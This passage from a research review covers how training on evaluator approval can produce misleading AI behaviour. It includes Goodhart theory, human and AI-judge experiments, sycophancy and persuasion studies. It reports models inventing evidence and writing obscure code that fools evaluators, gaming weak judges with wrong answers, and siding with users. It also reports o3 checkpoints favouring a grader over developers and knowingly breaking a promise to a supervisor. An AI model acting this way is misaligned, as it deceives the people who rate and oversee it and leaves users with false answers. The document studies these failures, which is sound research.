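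The condition holds in another example, in which the agent installs a Python library. A successful installation produces no message, so the agent can prove it succeeded only by showing a long log that the user dislikes. An evaluator who doubts silent successes trains the agent to produce the log, but the ratings contain enough information to infer that the user would rather not have it. In four tests with simulated evaluators, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that took the evaluator's beliefs into account found it three times. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three to luck because, according to their theory, the ratings had left the reward ambiguous.

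Nobody has a full description of what a real evaluator believes, and the model in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) does not require one. It assumes that people judge work by a limited set of features, and that a rating is the sum of each feature's value multiplied by how strongly the evaluator believes the feature is present. If developers know that an evaluator believed OpenAI's simulated robot had grasped the ball, they can attribute her approval to grasping.

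The ratings determine the evaluator's values if her beliefs vary enough. Suppose she always believes that a program is fast and secure, or that it is neither. Her ratings then show how much she values the two qualities together, but not how much she would value a program that is fast and insecure. Lang and Forré prove that developers need not know her beliefs exactly, as long as their model of her is flexible enough to represent her true beliefs and still leaves no ambiguity about her values. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI system, but have not tested this.

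### Heavy tails and strong optimisation

Many reward models give scores with no upper limit, which allows another kind of failure. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an output and X is the error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. How often X takes extreme values largely determines whether raising U also raises V.

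An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so one day's loss can outweigh years of ordinary trading. If the sum of two independent quantities is enormous and only one of them is heavy-tailed, that one probably accounts for most of the total.

RLHF penalizes a policy for moving away from the starting model. The penalty contains a logarithm whose average over the policy's answers is called the *KL divergence*. Kwa and colleagues prove that when scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average score with almost no KL divergence. Such a policy very occasionally gives an answer whose score contains a huge error, and otherwise behaves like the starting model.

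Suppose the policy gives answers with an error above *t* with probability 10/*t*. This adds about 10 points or more to the average score, however large *t* is. The table compares the KL divergence this requires when the starting model's error has a heavy tail, exceeding *t* with probability 1/*t*³, and when it has a light tail, exceeding *t* with probability e^(−*t*).

| Error above | How often the policy does this | Cost, heavy tail | Cost, light tail |
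|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the penalty falls almost to zero. In the last row, the policy behaves like the starting model 99.99% of the time, so in ordinary use it is no more valuable than that model, however high its average score. With the light tail, the penalty still works. Kwa and colleagues prove that if V and X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the true value grows without limit as developers relax the penalty.

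Independence is a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues construct an error that is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true value, but is nonzero only for mediocre outputs (V between −1 and 1). Almost all the highest scores then belong to mediocre outputs with large positive errors, and selecting more strictly brings no lasting gain in true value. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some form of dependence explains why earlier experiments found true quality falling under heavy optimisation, even though the two reward models they themselves examined seemed to have light tails.

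*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the error is independent of the true value. In one case, where the true value has a light tail and the error a heavy one, the true value of the top-scoring outputs falls towards zero. It falls faster when the error's tail is less heavy, because of how the error depends on the true value. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes three outcomes of strong optimisation: the true value keeps rising, the score stops being informative, or the true value falls.

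The method of optimisation also matters. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) considers a system that draws *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. For a broad class of reward distributions, including some with heavy tails, the expected score of the chosen answer grows no faster than a power of log *n*. A system that draws a thousand answers is unlikely to find an error that occurs once in a billion answers, whereas a trained policy can learn to produce that error often.

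Putting an upper limit on the score rules out the catastrophic case, because a few extreme outputs can no longer dominate the average. The limit doesn't help when the evaluator accepts ordinary wrong answers. Zhou's judge gave yes-or-no verdicts, which have such a limit, and still approved far more answers than were right.

### More capable systems

Several recent models describe what happens as the system improves. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) builds on work in economics by Holmström and Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that workers with several duties shift effort towards the ones their employer can measure. The paper assumes that the number of ways an agent's work can be good or bad grows with the number of combinations of its tools, while developers can add only a limited number of checks per tool. With five checks per tool, ten tools give 45 pairs and 50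 checks, but a hundred tools give 4,950 pairs and only 500 checks. As the number of tools grows, the share of quality that developers measure falls towards zero. This result follows from the assumption about growth, which may not hold in practice, because one good test of the final result might cover thousands of combinations.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) measures how much information about people's true goals went into the reward. Unless the amount is astronomical, a capable enough agent that maximises the reward causes a catastrophe. The paper also proves a more hopeful result, which it calls Goldilocks' law. However little information developers supply, there is some reward for which a sufficiently constrained agent improves on the present state of affairs. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find that reward or to determine how much constraint is enough.

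### Real evaluators

The evaluators in these models are simpler than people. Lang and colleagues' evaluator calculates an expected value over everything that might have happened and has no hidden motives or moods. They call this assumption unrealistic but optimistic, and expect real evaluators to cause problems at least as bad. Their model also leaves out persuasion, because what the evaluator sees depends on the state of the computer and never directly on what the agent chooses to tell them.

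Zhou's panel theorem measures plausibility on a single scale, so it has little bearing on a panel whose members may be fooled by different things, such as a lawyer and an engineer reading the same report. Developers can check how closely judges' errors agree on questions with known answers, but this may differ on the hard-to-check tasks where developers most need the panel.

Kwa and colleagues' theorems describe the limit of very strong optimisation, but developers stop optimising well before that limit. The two reward models the team tested had learned from particular sets of ratings, so light tails in those models are only indirect evidence about the errors of the people or AI systems that gave the ratings. We can't work out from theory what a tired, rushed contractor's false positive rate is, or how much it rises after the policy has trained on his verdicts. To measure either, researchers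 have to give evaluators work whose faults they already know.

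## Experiments with human evaluators

In 2024, Wen and colleagues measured how often human evaluators accept wrong answers, and how much that rate rises after a model is trained on a proxy for human approval. They trained two language models with RLHF and had people judge each model's work from before and after the training, without telling them which version had produced it. The judging took about 150 hours.

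### Two tasks and three rewards

The first task came from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Each question came with the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and a policy built on Meta's Llama 2 had to pick one and argue for it. The second task came from APPS, a collection of programming problems, and a policy built on DeepSeek-Coder had to write a Python program for each. Both models had seven billion parameters, which was small for the time.

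Wen and colleagues hired 45 people to judge the answers and 20 to judge the programs. After a trial round, they dropped those who were careless, cheated or simply agreed with the model, which left 35 and 10. The 35 who judged answers came from the freelancing site Upwork, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes for each answer and could see the passage. The ten who judged programs were students of computer science or electronic engineering. They had ten minutes for each program and could run the code on their own tests. Correct verdicts earned more money than wrong ones.

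The training used three rewards. Two came from reward models for the reading task, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about the same kind of question and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the replies of two chatbots. There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the policy when its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule agreed with a human evaluator almost as well as two evaluators agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63).

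| Reward used in training | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The model's accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. After training with the task-specific reward model, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase in those rates does not come from the trained model failing on different questions.

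Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the reward, made more mistakes on the trained model's work, so the increase did not come from a few gullible people. Evaluators were still trying. Those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, 558 seconds on average against 540, and wrote slightly more tests.

### How the wrong answers changed

Both versions of the reading model made up evidence. Before RLHF, the invented evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other within the same argument. After RLHF, it defended one answer consistently, and its fallacies were harder to spot. In one case, the model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing.

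The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. They also contained fewer of the slips that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one example, the earlier model's program passed 58% of the full set of tests and the trained model's passed only 27%. Evaluators easily found the fault in the earlier model's program because its structure was clear. They could not follow the trained model's program, so they relied on their own tests, all of which it passed.

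People also became more confident in their mistakes. On the reading task, more of them marked wrong answers as correct with 100% confidence. On the programming task, the increase was mostly at 75% confidence, perhaps because they knew the problems were hard.

Wen and colleagues also tried to catch the errors with a probe of the network's internal activity. The same kind of probe had detected bad code almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage programs, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained model. A detector that works on deliberate sabotage may therefore be of little help in finding errors that training has made persuasive by accident.

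To check whether more training of any kind would make a model more convincing, Wen and colleagues trained the models on correctness itself, rewarding the right choice of answer or a program that passed every test. People then judged a random 160 of the original 250 questions for each task. Accuracy rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than under the other rewards. On the reading task, this reward did not encourage good explanations, so the arguments were weak and evaluators often said they were unsure. A developer comparing the models by their gains in approval would have preferred the ones whose accuracy had hardly improved.

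### The dispute over the reading task

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) had planned to build on this work but found problems in its code. Their paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reports that the reward models never received the passage that each question was about, and that the policy received only the beginning because the code cut its input off at fewer than 500 tokens. They used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages contained enough information to settle the question, and its answer was no for 86% to 88% of them.

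A policy in this position can seldom work out the right answer, and its reward model could not recognise it anyway, so training can only improve how the argument sounds. Chandna and colleagues noticed the problem because each of their retrained policies gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then reran the Chatbot Arena version of the experiment, but gave both models the whole passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and required the policy to reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

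In a further run, Chandna and colleagues again removed most of the passage but kept the other two changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as they expected, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text explains why the policy could not learn to answer correctly, but not fully why the first policy's accuracy fell. The choice of model or the order of reasoning and answer must have mattered too. Chandna and colleagues take this as a sign that the result is fragile.

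Wen and colleagues replied in a longer version of the critique. They wrote that they had withheld the passage on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long article, and that shortened inputs are common in widely used training software. They stood by their claim that the deception was unintended, saying that they had built flaws into the reward but had not prompted the models to deceive people or rewarded them for doing so. Their original paper described the set-up as a standard RLHF pipeline and did not mention either restriction. The omission matters because other papers often cite the study as a natural example of misalignment, as one commenter noted in the LessWrong discussion of the critique.

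Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but object that this experiment provides little evidence of how strongly ordinary RLHF leads models to act on that incentive. The objection seems right for the reading task. The evaluators did accept more wrong answers, but the model had been trained on a reward computed without access to the truth, whereas most contractors who rate answers in ordinary RLHF can see at least part of it.

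The evaluators also had the whole passage, which the policy did not, so they were not judging a system that understood the story better than they did. But they had only three minutes, and the policy had learned to write arguments whose flaws were hard to find in that time. This is a different worry from a system that is smarter than its evaluators, because a system can mislead them without knowing the answer itself.

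The programming result is better supported, because passing two tests is weak but real evidence that a program works. However, the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and it also limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues thought these faults could explain part of the effect but would be somewhat surprised if they explained most of it. Nobody has shown how large the effect would be without them.

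### Advice that takes the user's side

The evaluators in these experiments had no reason apart from their pay to prefer one verdict to another, but people who ask a chatbot about a quarrel usually have one. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) drew attention to *sycophancy*, a system's tendency to agree with users or flatter them. Wen and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that people approve flawed answers when the answers are sycophantic. They also point out that its human study used a model explicitly instructed to deceive, so it could not show how people respond to ordinary sycophancy.

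Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested replies much closer to those of commercial chatbots. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

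Three experiments with 2,405 people followed. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either backed them or agreed with the forum's verdict. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. The researchers compared two versions of the chatbot, one set to endorse people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do and one made less agreeable.

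Participants who received the agreeable replies felt more in the right, by about 25% in the live conversations and by 43% and 62% in the two imagined ones. They were also 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Neither a warmer tone nor telling people that a reply came from a person instead of an AI system detectably changed either effect.

Even so, participants thought the agreeable replies were better. In an earlier version of the paper by Cheng and colleagues (2025), which covers two of the three experiments, participants rated the agreeable replies about 9% higher in quality in each. Participants also trusted the agreeable model more and were more inclined to use it again. The difference in ratings is modest, but it favored the agreeable replies in both experiments, so it would not average out over many ratings.

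The experiments are evidence of an incentive toward sycophancy, but they cannot show how sycophantic a model trained on the ratings would become, because the researchers did not train one. The right answer is also harder to determine than it is with a computer program. The forum's verdict is a popular vote based on one side of the story. The live experiment had no outside verdict, and some of the people whom the chatbot reassured may well have behaved reasonably.

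Contractors might not share the preference, since a stranger's quarrel has nothing to do with them. Chandna and colleagues make a similar distinction. They accept that optimising for *users'* feedback has already led to misleading behaviour in real products, most famously GPT-4o's flattery in 2025, but they regard feedback from paid annotators as importantly different. The imagined disputes give some reason to doubt that the difference is large, because participants rated the agreeable reply higher even though they had not behaved badly to anyone and were only picturing themselves as the person in the story.

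### What makes a model persuasive

The largest experiments on how AI systems change people's minds concern politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers instructed the model to move participants towards a given position. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

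One method for making models more persuasive closely resembles RLHF. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the other person's opinion. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. Among open-source models, this added 2.3 points to the average shift. It raised the average shift for a small model with eight billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, matching a much larger version of GPT-4o. Models that companies had already trained heavily gained less, about 0.6 points on average. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful conversations made no clear difference.

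Personalization and scale mattered less than many people had feared. Giving the model information about the participant added less than half a point, and the researchers estimated that ten times as much computation in the initial training would add about 1.6 points. By comparison, two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in OpenAI's later training were 3.5 points apart.

The most effective instruction was to use facts and evidence, which shifted opinions by an average of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply being told to be as persuasive as possible. Across instructions and training methods, models that made more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive.

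Accuracy usually fell as persuasiveness rose. An AI fact-checker, whose scores closely matched those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. When told to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, up from fewer than ten under other instructions, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The newer version's accuracy was also about 12.5 percentage points lower than the older version's. Selecting replies with the reward model lowered the open-source models' accuracy by about 2 percentage points, even though accuracy was not part of the reward.

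False claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Once they accounted for the total number of claims, the number of false ones made no detectable difference. More likely, a model pushed to produce a lot of evidence runs out of good evidence and adds bad evidence. Rewarding persuasiveness would not stop this, because people respond to the bad evidence too.

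In a follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, whom they paid to prepare. The models still moved opinions about 6 points further than the debaters did. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. After the coaching, these debaters were still about 4 points behind the AI.

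The gap closed only when the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length. Without these limits, it sent messages of nearly 300 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. With them, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Participants could hardly tell when the claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other party had lied or made things up.

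### Changing an opinion and approving bad work

These results do not carry over directly to evaluators. Questions about immigration or taxes have no answer key, so a shift of ten points isn't an error in the way that approving a broken program is. Some participants may have changed their minds because they heard a good argument. An average shift also isn't a false positive rate, although it can include many people who reversed their position. In the 2026 study, 48% of those who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to people.

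The participants also had a different task. They were not asked to look for mistakes or paid for finding them, and they could not test a political opinion as they could test code by running it. The models were instructed to persuade, unlike those in Wen and colleagues' study. An evaluator who expects errors and can test for them ought to be harder to persuade than someone paid to chat about policy.

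Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring for an election months away, but it doesn't help an RLHF evaluator, whose approval has to last only until he enters a rating. The reward model is trained on that rating even if he later realizes it was a mistake.

The most important finding for approval is probably that a long answer full of specific claims impresses people whether or not the claims are true. A hurried evaluator can check only a few of them. A client who gets a forty-page report on his wiring may feel better informed than one who gets a single page, even though the longer report contains more that he could miss.

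### Evaluators who are much further behind

Wen and colleagues ran the only one of these experiments that tests how training for approval changes evaluators' verdicts on work with known faults. The same model answers the same questions before and after training, and the evaluators do not know which version they are judging, so the training is the only plausible cause of a large, consistent rise in approval. Results from the models trained on correctness show that the type of reward matters, not just the extra training.

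However, the method needs a ground truth, which restricts it to questions that somebody can already answer. The experimenters had to impose a time limit because the evaluators could probably have judged a seven-billion-parameter model quite well without one. More time would probably help these evaluators, but it might not help someone judge a particle accelerator based on physics they don't understand.

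Wen and colleagues used a single time limit for each task and did not compare weaker evaluators with stronger ones, so their results don't show how the false positive rate grows as the system's advantage over its evaluators increases. Repeating the programming experiment with limits of ten minutes, an hour and a day would be a start. If the effect disappeared with the one-hour limit, haste would be the main cause, and developers could remove much of the effect by paying evaluators for more time.

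Mathematics might allow a harder test. Researchers could train a strong model to write proofs in ordinary prose that mathematicians find convincing, using statements that a proof checker has already settled as true or false. Even if the statements were too difficult for any of the mathematicians to settle alone, the experimenters would know which of their verdicts were wrong. Safety assessments have no such checker, so experimenters there could not find errors more reliably than the evaluators they were studying.

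## Experiments with AI judges

Researchers can use a small AI model as the judge to study what happens when an evaluator is much less capable than the system it evaluates. They can check the judge's verdicts by using questions with an answer key. They can also make either the judge or the system stronger, hold the judge fixed throughout training, and collect far more verdicts than people could give in the same time.

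AI judges are also worth studying for their own sake because they now do much of the rating in training. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) give two reasons for this shift from human raters. Models produce more and longer work than people can inspect, and people may need a model's help to find errors in tasks that approach or exceed expert difficulty.

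An early experiment of this kind replaced people with a reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated the scores of one large reward model as the truth, because enough human labels would have cost too much. The large model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels and optimised policies against the smaller ones. The true score rose at first and then fell. When the policy drew many answers and kept the one with the highest score, the true score followed the formula

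true score = d(α − βd),

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β depend on the smaller reward model. The true score peaks when *d* reaches α/2β. Beyond α/β, the chosen answers are worse than the starting model's ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues also found that the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model did no more than stopping the training early would have done, though they warned that this might depend on their settings. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), later work found a similar rise and fall in methods that train on comparisons without a reward model.

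In this experiment, the large reward model's scores defined the truth, so it could not be wrong. The experiment measured how far a reward model departs from its evaluator, but not the evaluator's own mistakes. To study those mistakes, researchers need a judge whose verdicts they can check independently.

### More convincing wrong answers

Zhou's four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model initially approved 72% of its own maths answers, when only 21% were right. Zhou then trained it on its own verdicts. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 practice questions and judged them. Training made it more likely to write answers like those it had accepted and less likely to write ones like those it had rejected. Afterwards, the judge approved 94% of the model's answers to the test questions, when only 20% were right.

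The judge may have become more lenient, since the same model wrote and judged the answers. To check this, Zhou had the original, untrained judge mark wrong answers from before and after the first round, on a smaller set of 128 questions. Its false positive rate rose from 65% to 89%, so the answers themselves must have changed. The wrong answers it accepted were neatly laid out and shorter on average than before, but their arithmetic was wrong. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval and kept everything else the same, accuracy rose by about three percentage points and the gap between approval and accuracy hardly changed.

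The new errors also fooled judges that were not used in training. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted in one of the three training runs.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters (the model's own judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 76% | 92% |
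| Small Qwen3, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

When Zhou rewarded only answers that all three judge families accepted, the share of wrong answers accepted by all three rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a larger Qwen3 judge that was not part of the reward also rose, from 56% to 85%, so the policy had found errors that language models in general tend to accept.

A small change in procedure made the judge accept far fewer wrong answers. Zhou first told it to recompute the answer independently and to reject when uncertain, and it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then made it write down its own answer before comparing, with the policy's answer still in view, and the rate fell to 1.2%. Under the first instruction, the policy's answer had apparently influenced the judge's recalculation. Zhou also used, as the training reward, a version of the judge that solved each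 problem without seeing the policy's answer. This version accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three training runs. Accuracy stayed flat in those runs too, so the better judge prevented the deception but did not improve the model's maths.

Having the judge write its own solution first helps only if the judge can solve the problem. Zhou tested this on programming problems by drawing 16 programs for each one and keeping a program the judge accepted. When a judge with eight billion parameters wrote its own solution first, the gap between approval and accuracy fell from 38 percentage points to 23. With a judge of 1.7 billion parameters, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 points to 64.

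Much of the effect in the maths experiment came from an artificial restriction. Zhou turned off the policy's step-by-step reasoning to keep its accuracy low, which left many wrong answers for the judge to accept. When the policy could reason freely, it started at 84% accuracy and the gap after training was under nine points. On a set of factual questions that the model mostly answered correctly, the judge approved slightly fewer answers than were right.

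Zhou defends the restriction by arguing that hard problems lower accuracy in the same way without anyone interfering. The programming experiment gives this some support. The policy reasoned at length but got only about 30% of its programs right, and the judge's approval rate was 27 points higher than that before any training or selection. Results also varied when Zhou repeated the maths experiment five times with a Gemma model. Approval rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs, with no detectable change in accuracy, and did not rise in the other two.

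### The judge's quality and the gap

Zhou's judge was the same model as the policy, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the judge's own quality from the effect of how much better or worse it is than the policy. This matters for forecasts because, if reliability depends on the gap between them, a fixed judge becomes less reliable with every improvement in the policy, whereas if it depends on the judge's own quality, a good enough judge might keep working for some time as policies improve.

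Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the two by training policies of two sizes against judges of many sizes. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. After training on 2,000 worked solutions, they solved 33% and 61% of a test set of grade-school maths problems, respectively. Wang used eight judges from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families and tested 12 combinations of policy and judge, with two to four training runs for each. Each judge was given the problem and the solution and could answer only yes or no, without reasoning first. The training used no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

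Wang measured a judge's quality before training as the chance that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A judge that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. These are the results for the smaller policy.

| Judge (billions of parameters) | Quality before training | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 0.89 | 16% | 47% |
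| Qwen2.5 (3) | 0.84 | 27% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 0.84 | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo 2 (7) | 0.83 | 27% | 89% |
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 0.76 | 45% | 91% |
| OLMo 2 (1) | 0.76 | 43% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 0.74 | 45% | 99% |

Training generally fooled better judges less. Wang measured how much a judge had been fooled by dividing the rise in its false positive rate by the largest rise possible. For the best judge in the table, the rate rose from 16% to 47%, which is 31 of a possible 84 percentage points, or about 0.37. Across all 12 combinations, this measure had a correlation of −0.69 with the judge's quality, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14.

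The errors the judges accepted were ordinary. In one problem, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy worked out all three numbers correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the best judge accepted the answer.

None of the 12 combinations raised the policy's accuracy by more than four percentage points on average, and accuracy collapsed under the weakest judges. The smaller policy fell from 33% to 2% when trained against the smallest OLMo judge. To test whether the judges caused the lack of improvement, Wang ran the same training but rewarded correct answers instead. The larger policy then gained 5.4 points, so the judges were probably the cause in its case. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance, so the training recipe may explain why it didn't improve under the judges.

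The evidence on the gap itself is less clear. Wang defined it as

gap = log-odds(judge's quality) − log-odds(policy's accuracy),

where the log-odds of *x* is log(x / (1 − x)). The smaller policy paired with the three-billion Qwen judge has a gap of about 2.4 in the judge's favour. The larger policy paired with the seven-billion judge has a gap of about 1.5. If the gap set the pace, the judge with the larger lead should have lasted at least as long. Instead, training fooled it about 3.5 times sooner, after roughly 26 steps instead of 90, and much more deeply. A second pair of combinations that Wang had picked in advance pointed the same way.

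Twelve combinations are still too few to settle the question. With only two policies, the second term in the formula took only two values, and among combinations with the same policy, a better judge always has a larger gap. The two explanations therefore give similar predictions for most of the data. The gap's correlation with how deeply training fooled the judge was −0.30, weaker than −0.69, but the uncertainty range for the difference between the two correlations just reaches zero. The combinations also share judges and policies, so they amount to fewer than 12 independent observations.

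Only one combination had a judge smaller than the policy, which is the case that matters most for outmatched evaluators. This judge came from a newer model family and solved 58.5% of the problems, almost as many as the policy. After training, the policy fooled it almost completely, but a judge of the same size as the policy had done just as badly, so the result could not show whether the gap had an effect. Wang cites a Google DeepMind experiment on debate in which weakening an already weaker judge made the hacking faster. Either the judge's lower quality or its larger disadvantage could explain that finding.

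### What it takes to be outmatched

In these experiments, the evaluator was usually more capable than the system it judged, although the word "outmatched" suggests the reverse. Zhou's judge could solve 93% of the problems working alone, while the policy with its reasoning turned off got about 20% right. Most of Wang's judges were several times larger than the policies, and most of the judges ended up accepting more than three-quarters of the wrong answers. An evaluator can know more than a system and still be unable to tell its good work from its bad, if training has lasted long enough for the system to learn which errors the evaluator accepts.

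Whether evaluators are outmatched also depends on what they do. Zhou's judge was outmatched when it assessed an answer directly, but not when it worked out the problem first. The client with the rewired flats is in a similar position if he knows how to test a circuit but only glances at the sockets.

The errors that training finds depend on the policy as well as the judge. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) multiplied how often the policy produced each flaw by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 of their main runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the flaw with the highest product.

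The argument that approval fails also assumes that more capable systems find more ways to exploit a given evaluator. These experiments give that premise little support. Wang's larger policy sometimes took longer than the smaller one to fool the same judge, and was never much better at fooling it. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found almost the same difference between apparent and true scores for both. But each study compared only two sizes, and all four policies were weak by current standards. Wang points to a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues in which more capable agents exploited flawed rewards more, sometimes with abrupt jumps. A comparison of two small models would not show such a jump.

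### Learning to follow the grader

Besides learning particular errors that convince the evaluator, a model might learn a general strategy of working out what the evaluator wants and doing that. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this strategy in versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different stages of one training run. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so these versions differ from the publicly released o3.

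A model that serves its users and a model that serves its grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) behave identically whenever the grader rewards what users want. To distinguish them, Højmark and colleagues gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what the grader prefers. They trained the first copy on thousands of fake articles, memos and transcripts saying, for instance, that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. The second copy learned the reverse. If the first copy uses double quotation marks more often than the second, the model is favoring the grader's preference over the leadership's.

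The researchers put the preferences into training documents because a capable model might identify a preference stated in the prompt as a test. They made the grader's preferences conflict with somebody else's because a model that learned only the grader's preferences might reasonably infer that users shared them.

During o3's training, the grader's influence grew relative to that of users and developers. This trend was strong on two of the four main coding tasks and mixed on the other two. The results of contests between users and developers alone changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that later versions had merely become better at learning from documents.

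Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty instead of quotation marks. In this test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. With an early version of o3, the first copy broke its promise 40% of the time and the second 24%. With a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%.

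The late version had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate even before it read any documents. So the documents about a grader that rewards finishing the task changed little, while the documents about a grader that rewards honesty made the model keep its promise. A developer who tested only the second copy would have seen a model that was honest 91% of the time.

This behaviour resembles Christiano's approval-directed agent, which takes the action it expects its overseer to rate most highly. The late version of o3 acted partly on the rating it predicted, but that rating was the grader's, and the model followed the grader against people with a much better claim to be its overseer. Training on an evaluator's scores may produce an agent that does aim at approval, but the approval of whoever or whatever gave the scores. The behaviour also resembles Cotra's "training game", in which a model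 knowingly puts reward ahead of what people intended. In one transcript the researchers selected, the late version reasons that the unit tests would fail if it were honest, decides to make the promise and break it, and calls this "explicit deception".

These results come from a single training run of one model family, and mostly from short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents repeatedly before the method gave reliable results. They tested it on models they had trained to please one particular party, and it usually identified which party, but it did less well on the model trained to please users. It also gave the expected result on an open OpenAI model that another organisation had trained to cheat on programming tests. When the documents reversed the grader's preference, that model's choices shifted by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for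 the original model.

### Persuading a model juror

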